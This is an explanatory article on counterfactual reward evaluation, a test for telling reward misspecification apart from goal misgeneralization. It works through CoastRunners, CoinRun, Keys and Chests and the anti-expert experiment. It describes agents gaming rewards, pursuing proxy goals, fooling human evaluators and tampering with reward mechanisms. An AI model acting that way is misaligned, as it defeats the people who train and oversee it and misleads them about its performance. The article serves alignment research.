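# Counterfactual reward evaluation: telling specification failures from goal misgeneralization

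## The failures the test separates

Counterfactual reward evaluation is a way to find out why an AI system trained on a reward, a numerical score for its behaviour, did something its designers did not want. An investigator takes the unwanted behaviour, typically from a setting that training never covered, and works out what reward the original scoring rule would have given it there. A high reward points to a flaw in the rule, which researchers call a specification failure, reward misspecification or specification gaming. If the reward is low but the system is still skilfully pursuing something, this points to goal misgeneralization, in which the system learned a different goal from the one the rule rewarded.

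Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart by watching a system, since in both a capable system competently does the wrong thing. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a DeepMind post by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), distinguishes them by the reward. In specification gaming, the system exploits a poor choice of reward. In goal misgeneralization, the reward may be sound, but the system's abilities carry over to a new setting while its goal does not generalize as the designers hoped.

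### How a reward trains a system

In reinforcement learning, a system, often called an agent, learns to take actions in an environment to maximize a given reward (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). At each moment the environment is in some state, such as the positions of everything on a video game's screen. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to the step. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

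A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, discounted so that later rewards count for less. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the return as r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + γ²r(s₃) + …, where r(s) is the reward for reaching state s and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Training runs the policy many times and adjusts it, usually by changing the parameters of a neural network, so that actions leading to a high return become more likely.

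After training, the policy can map observations to actions without the reward function. A high training return is therefore good evidence of how the policy acts in situations it encountered in training, but much weaker evidence of how it acts elsewhere.

The weakness arises because different policies could have earned the same return. Rohin Shah and colleagues explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that several learned functions can fit the training data and still differ in a new setting. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which a human engineer trains an agent on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that the engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, but they behave differently on adversarial code that the training data lacked.

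Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold before an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal in a new environment. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because otherwise it tends to memorize action sequences that fail when anything changes. Second, there must be a proxy goal that correlates with the reward in training but diverges from it in the new environment. They call these conditions weak because almost every real-world problem meets them. Whether an agent then learns the proxy depends mostly on its inductive biases, the tendencies of the model and the training algorithm to favor some solutions over others.

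In training, proxies often have an advantage over the rewarded goal because they may rest on simpler features or provide feedback more often. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of humans, whom evolution selected for genetic fitness but who mostly care about things like food and love. The paper's best-known agent earned reward only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, and the agent learned to run to the end of the level.

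### Three objectives

Explaining exactly what went wrong in such a case requires distinguishing three kinds of objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* uses the terms ideal, design and revealed objectives, which it adopts from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes much the same distinctions.

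The intended objective is what the designers wanted, whether or not they managed to write it down. The specified objective is whatever scored the system's behaviour in training. It can be a hand-written reward function, a procedure in which people rate the behaviour, or a reward model trained on human judgements to predict the score people would give. The pursued goal is the goal that best describes and predicts what the system does in a given setting. Ascribing a pursued goal to a system does not imply that the system represents that goal internally.

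A specification failure occurs when the specified objective differs from the intended one, while in goal misgeneralization the system pursues a goal other than the specified objective.

Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for R, the reward that the agent trains on. They use "behavioral objective" for R′, the different reward that the agent appears to optimize after the environment changes. These terms do little harm in their own experiments, where they take the training reward to be correct. But if the training reward were faulty, calling it the "intended objective" would imply that the designers intended the fault.

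| Term | *Goal Misgeneralization* | CSET | Langosco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | Ideal objective | The task the designer wants done | No separate term |
| Specified objective | Design objective | The proxy objective the designer specifies | "Intended objective" (R) |
| Pursued goal | Revealed objective | What the system actually does | "Behavioral objective" (R′) |

### The boat race

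The standard example of a faulty reward comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

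The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

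This is an especially clear specification failure. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race, but the objective it specified was the score, which the agent pursued very competently. We know how that objective rates the circling because the agent circled in the game it trained on, and its score was recorded.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn, but by OpenAI's own account they were the game's score. The diagnosis is the same either way, because it depends on which rule the training used, regardless of who wrote it.

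Krakovna and colleagues also describe a task in which the designers wanted a red Lego block to end up on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face while the agent was not touching the block, and the agent flipped the block upside down. Rewards based on human judgement instead of a formula can also fail this way. In another example, an agent learning to grasp an object from human feedback hovered between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluator. The specified objective in that case included the evaluator's ratings, even the mistaken ones.

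### Four outcomes in a new environment

The boat misbehaved in training, where its designers could watch it. The harder cases appear later, after a policy has trained to a high reward and moved somewhere else. In July 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in an essay titled *Outer vs inner misalignment*, considered a policy of this kind placed in a different environment without retraining, and distinguished four things that can happen:

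1. The policy behaves incompetently. This is a capability failure.
2. The policy behaves competently and desirably, which is what everyone hoped for.
3. The policy behaves competently but undesirably, and the original reward function gives the behaviour a high reward. Ngo calls this an outer alignment failure, or reward misspecification.
4. The policy behaves competently but undesirably, and the original reward function gives the behaviour a low reward. Ngo calls this an inner alignment failure, or goal misgeneralization.

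"Outer" refers to the training signal and "inner" to the policy that comes out of training.

The list needs the word "undesirable" because a behaviour's reward doesn't always match what the designers wanted. If "undesirable" simply meant low-reward, the third outcome would be impossible by definition, and the boat in the lagoon would count as a success. It would also be a mistake to treat every competent, low-reward behaviour as a failure. A boat trained on the CoastRunners score might, on a new track, ignore the targets and race to the finish. It would score badly but do exactly what OpenAI had wanted. Ngo adds the criterion because without it a policy could count as inner misaligned while being aligned with human values overall, which he finds strange.

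Someone therefore has to judge, without looking at the score, whether the behaviour was wanted. That is easy for a burning boat but can be harder in other cases. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from the flipped Lego block to the celebrated Move 37 that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. "Competent" also needs its own definition. A reader commenting on Ngo's essay observed that it cannot mean high-reward, given the fourth outcome, or desirable, given the third and fourth.

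Reward tampering does not fit neatly into this list. It occurs when a system interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward, for example by taking over the computer that calculates it. The tampered mechanism then gives a very high reward to behaviour that an untampered copy would score very low, so the test's result depends on which one is used. Researchers disagree about how to classify reward tampering. Ngo puts it in its own category, Krakovna and colleagues count it among the challenges of specification gaming, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. An investigator who suspects tampering should at least state which version of the reward produced the score.

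### The test and where it comes from

The test follows from the last two of Ngo's outcomes. It applies to behaviour that the designers did not want, in a setting where the system received no training feedback. The evaluator scores that behaviour with the specified objective, exactly as training would have. If the score is high, the case is a specification failure. If the score is low and the system is competently pursuing some other goal, it is goal misgeneralization. If the score is low and the system is acting incompetently, it is a capability failure and gives little evidence about the system's goals. The evaluation is counterfactual because the system received no reward in the new setting, so the evaluator asks what the reward would have been. Where people did the rating, the question is how they would have reacted, and *More examples of goal misgeneralization* frames it this way for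 a language model's answers.

The distinction goes back to the sixth footnote of a paper that Langosco and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. They write that misspecification produces unintended behaviour that still scores highly on the reward function, whereas misgeneralizing models "score *poorly* on the training reward because they are pursuing a different objective." The footnote distinguishes the two concepts as part of a discussion of related work and gives no procedure. Neither it nor the formal definition earlier in the paper specifies how low a reward must be to count as low. Ngo, who cites the paper, noted that sorting failures this way in practice requires someone to evaluate the original reward function in the new environment.

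Definitions of goal misgeneralisation that leave out the reward cannot separate it from specification failure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ascribes goal misgeneralisation to an agent that performs competently but pursues unintended goals on inputs unlike those it trained on. Suppose an agent trains on a version of CoastRunners in which targets never reappear, so it can get a high score only by following the course, and it learns to race properly. On a new track where targets do reappear, it starts to circle. This fits the definition, but the specified objective would give the circling a high score, so the fault lies in the score, as it did in the original game. Langosco and colleagues allow for this possibility when they note that a designer's faulty reward can work well in training and fail only afterwards, which means that the timing of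 a failure does not show which type it is.

Both categories are still in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, present "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation" as two ways in which a model can come to have goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. They attribute misspecification to an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, and misgeneralisation to a wrong lesson drawn from training data. Their example of misspecification is an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade the human evaluators more often, but didn't get more answers right. Their example of misgeneralisation is the agent that ran past the coin. They don't mention a score, but the score sorts these two examples the same way, because evaluators will rate a convincing answer highly, and an agent that misses the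 coin gets no reward for reaching it.

A single system can also have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out. The designers specify the goal imperfectly, and the system then generalizes badly from what they specified. For example, an agent trained on the CoastRunners score might learn to seek out the lagoon and keep circling there on a track where the lagoon holds no targets. It would score close to zero, so the test would classify the failure as goal misgeneralization, even though the score was a poor measure of racing from the start.

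## Running the test, step by step

The boat circling an empty lagoon earned close to zero, which counts as a low score because a boat that went looking for targets could have earned far more. On a track with no targets, every boat scores zero, even one that races perfectly. An investigator therefore needs scores for other behaviour in the same setting, and most of the work in counterfactual reward evaluation is choosing the settings and the comparisons.

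### The CoinRun experiment

The agent that ran past the coin is a good case to work through because its reward was simple enough to compute in any level. Langosco and colleagues trained it on CoinRun, a platform game in the Procgen suite with levels generated by a program. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode.

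In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent had never seen such levels. It still competently reached the end of the level, and it generally ignored the coin. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way.

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it sometimes, since a randomly placed coin may lie on the way to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin, which gives a base rate for a policy that ignores coins. Their trained agent missed the coin and ran to the end less often than this base rate predicts, so the coin may have influenced its route somewhat, even though the agent had only encountered coins at the end of a level. Deaths along the way could also explain part of the gap, because they counted only levels in which the agent both missed the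 coin and reached the end.

### The procedure

The full test has seven steps:

1. Write down the specified objective exactly as training used it.
2. Confirm that the system scored well on it in training.
3. Establish, without using the score, that the new behaviour is unwanted.
4. Choose distinguishing situations, in which the specified objective and the suspected proxy goal call for different behaviour.
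5. Score the unwanted behaviour in those situations.
6. Score the intended behaviour in the same situations.
7. Compare the two scores.

A small detail in how the objective is written down can change the verdict. In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' environments, an agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and spends one key on each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent made a detour to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. If the score is the number of chests opened, the detour doesn't affect it, but if the score is the discounted return, the detour lowers it because the agent opens the last chest later.

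How much lower depends on the discount factor. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built their own version of Keys and Chests with a discount factor γ of 0.999, so a chest opened at step s adds γ^(s−1) to the return. In a hypothetical example, one agent opens three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60, while another collects spare keys first and opens three at steps 60, 80 and 100. Their training returns are about 2.89 and 2.77, a difference of 4 percent that an investigator who only counted chests would miss. A longer detour could lower the return much more, because episodes in this version end after 128 steps and a chest left unopened by then earns nothing.

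The same care applies to any bonuses, penalties and rules for ending an episode. If people or a reward model did the scoring, the investigator needs the raters' instructions or the version of the reward model used in training. A description of the task is not enough. Someone who scored the CoastRunners boat on whether it finished the race would wrongly conclude that it had misgeneralized.

The training score matters because a policy that never learned its task gives no evidence about how its goal carried over. "Training" here means the situations the agent actually trained on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that most of their agents did well on Keys and Chests levels with few keys and many chests, the usual training levels. The agents that did worse had trained only on levels with many keys and few chests, so the usual levels were new to them.

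A high training score can't rule out a proxy goal, however. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for returns scaled between 0 and 1. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, and the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing is at most ε. Then some acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in the new setting, because a policy can lose at most 1 on each distinguishing level. For example, if one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.001 in average return.

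Deciding whether the new behaviour is unwanted is easy in CoinRun but was harder in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. Nobody can tell which was intended from the training mazes, because the target in them was always both yellow and a line. The designers have to say which feature they meant, preferably before anyone computes a score.

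### Choosing distinguishing situations

When the coin is next to the wall, an agent pursuing the coin and an agent pursuing the wall do the same thing and get the same reward, so evaluators can't tell from the reward which goal an agent is pursuing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this idea exact. Let R be the specified objective, which they call the true goal, and let R̃ be the proxy goal. Write V^R(π; θ) for the return that policy π can expect under R in level θ. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under R̃ is also optimal under R. For some constant C of at least 0, the level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy π that is optimal under R̃ falls more than C short of the best return under R:

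max V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ) > C,

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A larger C demands a wider gap, which makes the scores easier to tell apart despite chance variation.

The definition guarantees only that some way of pursuing the proxy scores badly, and a particular agent may pursue it in another way. For example, if a CoinRun level has two equally quick routes to the wall and the coin is on one of them, an agent heading for the wall might happen to take that route and earn the full 10. The most useful levels therefore have the coin off every quick route to the wall, perhaps in a dead end.

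The coin also has to be reachable. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' environments, a mouse looks for cheese that is normally in the top left corner of a maze, and the proxy goal is to go to that corner. Moving the cheese elsewhere usually makes a maze distinguishing. But their program placed walls at random, and in about 7 percent of the mazes it generated, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so an investigator should leave it out or allow for it when choosing a reference score.

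The choice of levels should depend only on their layout and the two goals, not on what the agent did in them. Picking only the levels in which the agent missed the coin guarantees an average of zero, even for an agent that seeks the coin and sometimes fails to reach it.

The reward itself may also be wrong in distinguishing situations, since the designers may never have considered them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training method that assumes the reward is reliable in these situations, but they concede that in practice it may be misspecified there. The test doesn't need this assumption, because scoring the intended behaviour alongside the unwanted behaviour can reveal an error in the reward.

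### Scoring and comparing

To score the unwanted behaviour, the investigator can run recorded trajectories through the reward function, or let the policy act in the new setting and record the reward without training on it. Both methods need many situations, because a single CoinRun level can only give 10 or 0, and one luckily placed coin would lead to the wrong conclusion.

The score for the intended behaviour can come from a person performing the task, a program that plans a solution, or another trained policy. For the mouse mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the shortest path to the cheese. If that path takes d steps, the best possible return is γ^(d−1). For Keys and Chests, their program compared 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests in each level.

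These calculations give the highest return available under the specified objective. The intended behaviour earns the same return if the designers wanted exactly what they rewarded, as in the mazes. But in CoastRunners, an investigator who used the highest known score as a stand-in for the intended behaviour would wrongly conclude that the boat was doing roughly what OpenAI wanted. The example of intended behaviour therefore has to come from someone who knows what the designers wanted.

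The comparison can come out in four ways. If the unwanted behaviour scores above the intended behaviour, the specification failed. The boat race is the clearest example.

If the unwanted behaviour scores below the intended behaviour, goal misgeneralization is a possible explanation. For example, running past a coin earns 0, while collecting it earns 10. But an agent that could no longer play the game would also earn 0, so the investigator still has to show that the agent remained competent.

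Both behaviours may score high, in which case the specification doesn't distinguish between them. This happens in Keys and Chests if the score is a plain count of chests opened, because an agent can open every chest whether or not it gathers useless keys. If the designers mind the wasted time, they left something out of the objective, which is a specification failure. Unlike in the boat race, though, the reward neither favoured nor discouraged the unwanted behaviour, so the agent's inductive biases determined which of the two it learned.

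Finally, both behaviours may score low, which means the specified objective does not carry over to the new setting. Suppose the yellow-line maze gives reward only for reaching a yellow line. The test maze has no yellow line, so the agent gets no reward whether it goes to the gem or to the red line. Its zero for reaching the gem is therefore not evidence of misgeneralization. The verdict would depend on whether the reward extends to red lines, which someone would have to decide first. A maze with unreachable cheese also gives two low scores, but only because no behaviour could earn reward there.

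### What counts as low

Judging whether a score is high or low requires a point of comparison. Marklund and colleagues observe that neither of the papers that established goal misgeneralization as a research topic formally defines a low reward, although *Goal Misgeneralization* shows how a random policy performs in two of its examples.

The gap is harmless in a single CoinRun level, where the agent gets either the full reward or none. It becomes a problem when an investigator averages over many levels, or when rewards can be partial, as in the Keys and Chests example, where the difference is 4 percent.

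To define when an AI system's performance is catastrophic, Marklund and colleagues review the reference values that other researchers have used. The most common is the best achievable score. Researchers call the shortfall from this score regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues use it to measure how badly an agent has done. A perfect agent has no regret, but positive regret alone doesn't show that an agent has learned the wrong goal. For example, an agent that collects every coin a little slowly has some regret.

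Dividing regret by the distance between the best and worst achievable scores puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. But an agent with the wrong goal usually isn't trying to get the worst score. Marklund and colleagues make this point about catastrophes, where the main worry is an AI system whose goals leave out what people care about, not one that is out to harm them. In CoinRun, an agent trying to minimize its score would steer around coins, whereas an agent heading for the wall picks some up by accident and so would score above the minimum even if it ignored coins.

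Inaction or random action is a more natural zero point for such an agent. Mnih and colleagues (2015) scored video game play on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Marklund and colleagues warn that the effects of random actions depend on the environment. An agent acting at random would change very little in the building game Minecraft, but it might do great damage in a more fragile environment.

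Some researchers compare a policy with a single chosen baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues, for instance, say that a policy hacks a reward if it beats a reference policy on that reward but does worse on the true reward. Marklund and colleagues object that a single baseline provides no scale, so a policy barely worse than the reference looks the same as one that is much worse.

Their own definition uses two reference values. The baseline value V∅ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a trajectory that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

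V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

In their toy example, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so a performance of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic because it is halfway between the two. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), another paper by the same authors, also sets its threshold between two reference values but lets the analyst choose any point within a range.

Neither threshold can be used in the test unchanged, because both papers measure performance by the designers' real preferences, while the test measures it by the specified objective. The test still needs two reference points, and the investigator has to choose a cutoff between them. Choosing it before computing any scores at least prevents the investigator from adjusting it to suit the result.

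### A normalized score

The simplest way to use two reference points is to normalize the score:

normalized score = (policy score − random score) / (reference score − random score).

A policy that does as well as random gets a normalized score of 0, and one that matches the reference gets 1. The score is negative if the policy does worse than random, and above 1 if it beats the reference. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the score, so a coin can be worth 1 or 10. In CoastRunners, the circling boat outscored human players by 20 percent. If those players are the reference and a boat steered at random would have earned nothing, the circling boat's normalized score is 1.2. When the reference is the behaviour the designers wanted, a score above 1 indicates a specification failure.

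The investigator should check the denominator before the numerator. If the reference policy scores barely more than the random one, the denominator is close to zero and the normalized score can be extremely large or small. This happens when the specified objective doesn't carry over, and in that case the investigator shouldn't report a normalized score.

The agent's own training score is a convenient reference but can mislead, because the new situations may be harder, or some of them impossible. If the mouse can't reach the cheese in 7 percent of mazes, even a perfect policy would fall short of a perfect average, and comparison with the training score would count that shortfall as the agent's failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained separate agents only on distinguishing levels and used their return on the test levels to judge how much it was reasonable to expect. These agents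 had the same network design and faced the same kind of levels, so the comparison allowed for both the difficulty of the task and the limits of the learning method.

But such a reference requires another training run, and if that run goes poorly, the reference score will be too low. The reference also reflects any flaw in the specified objective. A policy trained on the CoastRunners score on a new track might well find a new lagoon, and the original boat, circling in the same place, would get a normalized score of about 1. That would correctly show that circling scores highly under the objective, but not how a boat that raced would score. Someone has to watch the reference policy as well as the failing one, and score an example of the intended behaviour separately if the reference policy behaves differently from what was intended.

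### Why overlapping goals give middling scores

Many real scores will land in the middle. In CoinRun, an agent that heads for the wall earns the full 10 when the coin is on its way and 0 when it isn't. If the coin is on its way in 40 percent of levels, the agent averages 4. A clumsy agent that seeks the coin and gets it 40 percent of the time also averages 4, so the mean doesn't show which one has the wrong goal.

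Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later reran the experiment in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. On its own, that result could mislead readers into thinking the agent usually does what its designers wanted.

Armstrong and colleagues then tried a crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and they think it plausible that the whole difference came from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. Their observations of the agent support this. In one level, it went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall,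 with the coin visible behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent of their own, called ACE, that explored some of the new levels without receiving any reward there. It came up with two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a single piece of human feedback could tell it which was correct. ACE got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. It is a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, and it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so it makes a rather weak reference. But it shows how much the choice of reference points matters:

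| Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Normalized score of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| No coins | Every coin | 0.59 |
| The crude rightward policy | ACE | 0.22 |
| The crude rightward policy | Every coin | 0.08 |

The choice of zero point changes the score most. The crude policy isn't fully random, since it never goes left. A policy that chose among all the actions at random would presumably collect fewer coins, which would make the trained agent look better. A random policy is the natural zero for measuring how highly the specified objective rates the behaviour overall. To find out whether the agent is responding to the coin, it's better to use a policy that moves toward the wall and ignores the coin. The crude policy and Langosco and colleagues' invisible coin both provide this kind of baseline, in different ways. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the earlier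 one because the two teams used different baselines, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization also avoids the word "low". In training, the agent must behave like a policy that maximizes the specified objective R and also like one that maximizes some other reward R′. In the new setting, it must still behave like the policy that maximizes R′ but no longer like the one that maximizes R. They don't say how similar two policies have to be, so this definition is vague too. But it can cover an agent that picks up more than half the coins on its way to somewhere else.

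Breaking the average down by situation often explains a middling score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze, keeping the walls and starting point the same and moving only the cheese, and mapped an agent's average return for each cheese position. Such a map can show that an agent succeeds near the corner and fails elsewhere, which an overall average would hide. In CoinRun, one could similarly separate levels where the coin lies on the way to the wall from levels where it doesn't. A coin-seeking agent should do reasonably well in both groups, and a wall-seeking agent only in the first.

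### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent trains on levels like those in CoinRun. It gets a reward of 10 for collecting the coin, which is always beside the end wall. Unlike in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, a level continues after the agent collects the coin, both in training and in the test. The designers want the agent to collect coins and have confirmed that it scored well in training. They then run it once on each of 100 new levels, with the coin in a random reachable place. It collects the coin in 35 levels and reaches the end wall in 92.

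The agent's mean reward is 35 × 10 / 100 = 3.5. A random policy averages 0.5 on the same levels. A reference policy, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, averages 9.5, and the designers have watched it and seen that it goes to the coin. The normalized score is

(3.5 − 0.5) / (9.5 − 0.5) = 3 / 9 ≈ 0.33.

The agent did clearly worse than the intended behaviour, which makes goal misgeneralization a candidate. It missed the coin in 65 levels and failed to reach the wall in only 8, so it reached the wall in at least 57 of the levels where it missed the coin. Most of its failures therefore did not come from getting stuck or dying early.

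Because the test used only 100 levels, the agent's true rate of collecting coins is uncertain. If the levels are independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 26 to 44 percent. If we treat the other two means as exact, this gives normalized scores between about 0.23 and 0.44. The whole interval is far below 1, so testing more levels would be unlikely to change the comparison with the reference policy.

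The score of 0.33 could still reflect a weak tendency to seek coins. Suppose the designers make the coin invisible and run a policy that heads for the wall, and it passes through the coin's position in 33 of 100 levels. If they use this policy's mean of 3.3 as the zero point, the agent's normalized score drops to (3.5 − 3.3) / (9.5 − 3.3), or about 0.03. A difference of two coins could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the agent responds to the coin at all.

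Now suppose the training code contained a different reward, which gave 10 points for reaching the end wall and nothing for the coin, perhaps because a programmer assumed that the two would always go together. The designers still wanted the coin. The agent's 100 trajectories are the same, but its mean reward is now 9.2. Assume for simplicity that under this reward, too, a random policy averages 0.5 and a policy trained in the new levels averages 9.5.

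| The same 100 trajectories | Reward for the coin | Reward for the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Levels in which the agent earns 10 | 35 | 92 |
| Mean score | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Random mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reference mean | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Normalized score | 0.33 | 0.97 |

The verdict changes from possible goal misgeneralization to specification failure, because the objective was wrong and the agent does almost as well on it as any agent could be expected to.

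The kind of specification failure depends on the intended behaviour. An agent that goes to the coin and stops would rarely reach the wall, so it would score far below the agent that ran past. An agent that collects the coin and then continues to the wall would score about as well as the one that ran past, which would mean the reward does not depend on collecting the coin. In both cases, the designers would need to correct the reward before they could expect training to produce an agent that seeks coins.

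Abdel Sadek and colleagues rescored their agents similarly, using proxy rewards the agents had never trained on, such as 1 point for first reaching the top left corner. They wanted to check that agents with a low score on the specified objective were still good at something. A high score under a substitute reward can show that they were, but not which of the table's two columns applies. To determine that, the designers have to know which reward the training run used. They can't learn this from the agent's training record, because with the coin always beside the wall, both rewards would have given the agent practically the same score.

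## Ruling out capability failures

A low score is evidence of a wrong goal only if the agent could still act competently in the new setting. A CoinRun agent that falls into the lava at the start of a level gets the same score of zero as one that runs past the coin.

### The agent and the anti-expert

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah and colleagues produced both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in the same trained agent. The agent, MEDAL-ADR, came from an earlier DeepMind paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Cultural transmission here means learning a task from another actor that already knows how to do it.

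The agent moves through a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that is random in each episode and unknown to it at the start. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. It can observe its past reward, so it has the information to notice a mistake.

In training, a scripted partner called the expert visited the spheres in the correct order and dropped out at a random point in the episode. The agent was trained to predict the expert's relative position, but it got no reward for following the expert. Following saved it from having to find the order by trial and error, so it learned to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert left. The cultural transmission paper found that the agent could follow a partner perfectly even in complex games with six spheres, and that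 it coped with partners that moved erratically.

For the first failure, Shah's team flipped the agent's observations vertically. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which makes this a capability failure.

For the second failure, they left the observations unchanged and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always went to an incorrect next sphere and never dropped out. They ran 100 random seeds with each type of partner, in worlds 32 metres square with five spheres. The agent still found its way around the obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert to one wrong sphere after another and collected a penalty each time. It scored about as well as the expert when paired with the expert, but its score with the anti-expert was negative, far worse than the 0 or 1 that an agent would usually have earned by doing nothing or moving at random.

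A score this far below random suggests that the agent is still capable. An agent that has stopped working will rarely touch the spheres, or will touch right and wrong ones by chance, so it should score close to a random policy. Scoring much lower requires visiting wrong spheres reliably, which takes skill in a world full of obstacles. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a fault can also cause systematic errors. For example, an agent with reversed steering might do worse than chance at avoiding a hazard without having any goal of reaching it. The comparison also doesn't work for every reward. In CoinRun, the lowest possible score is 0, so an agent heading for the wall can't score far below a broken one.

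The anti-expert experiment is also useful because nobody designed the agent to fail this way. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes it as found "in the wild". But Shah's team could see what the agent was doing because its partner was right in front of it. In less obvious cases, an investigator can score the behaviour under the suspected proxy goal, compare how well goal-directed and undirected policies would explain it, or test whether a little extra training gets the agent to do the intended task.

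### Scoring the suspected goal

The simplest check is to write a reward function for the suspected proxy goal and use it to score the same behaviour. If the agent does badly under the specified objective but well under the proxy, it has kept at least the skills that the proxy requires. For the agent paired with the anti-expert, the proxy score could be the share of the partner's visits that the agent repeats. The agent with flipped observations would presumably do badly on this measure too.

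Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this check in a study of how to prevent goal misgeneralization. They compared standard training, which maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels, with minimax regret training, in which an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is largest and the agent trains on those levels. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the same levels. This guarantee assumes a perfect adversary and an agent that can observe the whole level.

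They tested the methods in three grid-world environments, varying the share of training levels that were distinguishing:

| Environment | Reward in training | Score for the suspected proxy | Share of distinguishing levels at which standard training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1 for reaching the cheese | 1 for first reaching the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1 for reaching the cheese | 1 for reaching the dish | About 1% |
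| Keys and Chests | 1 for each chest opened | Average number of keys held | About 10% |

In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and the dish are in the same place in ordinary levels and in different places in distinguishing levels. The researchers included the dish several times in the agent's observations to encourage the agent to learn the proxy.

When distinguishing levels were rarer in training than the table shows, agents from standard training had low true returns on new distinguishing levels. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer such levels to generalize correctly. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, 1 percent was enough for all of them. They were less reliable in Keys and Chests, where the best possible return is hard to estimate from an agent's own attempts, and one did worse than standard training when it had to rely on such estimates.

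On these levels, proxy returns rose as true returns fell, because agents that had stopped reaching the cheese were reaching the corner or the dish instead. The same agents did well on ordinary levels. These results are good evidence of goal misgeneralization in the two cheese environments.

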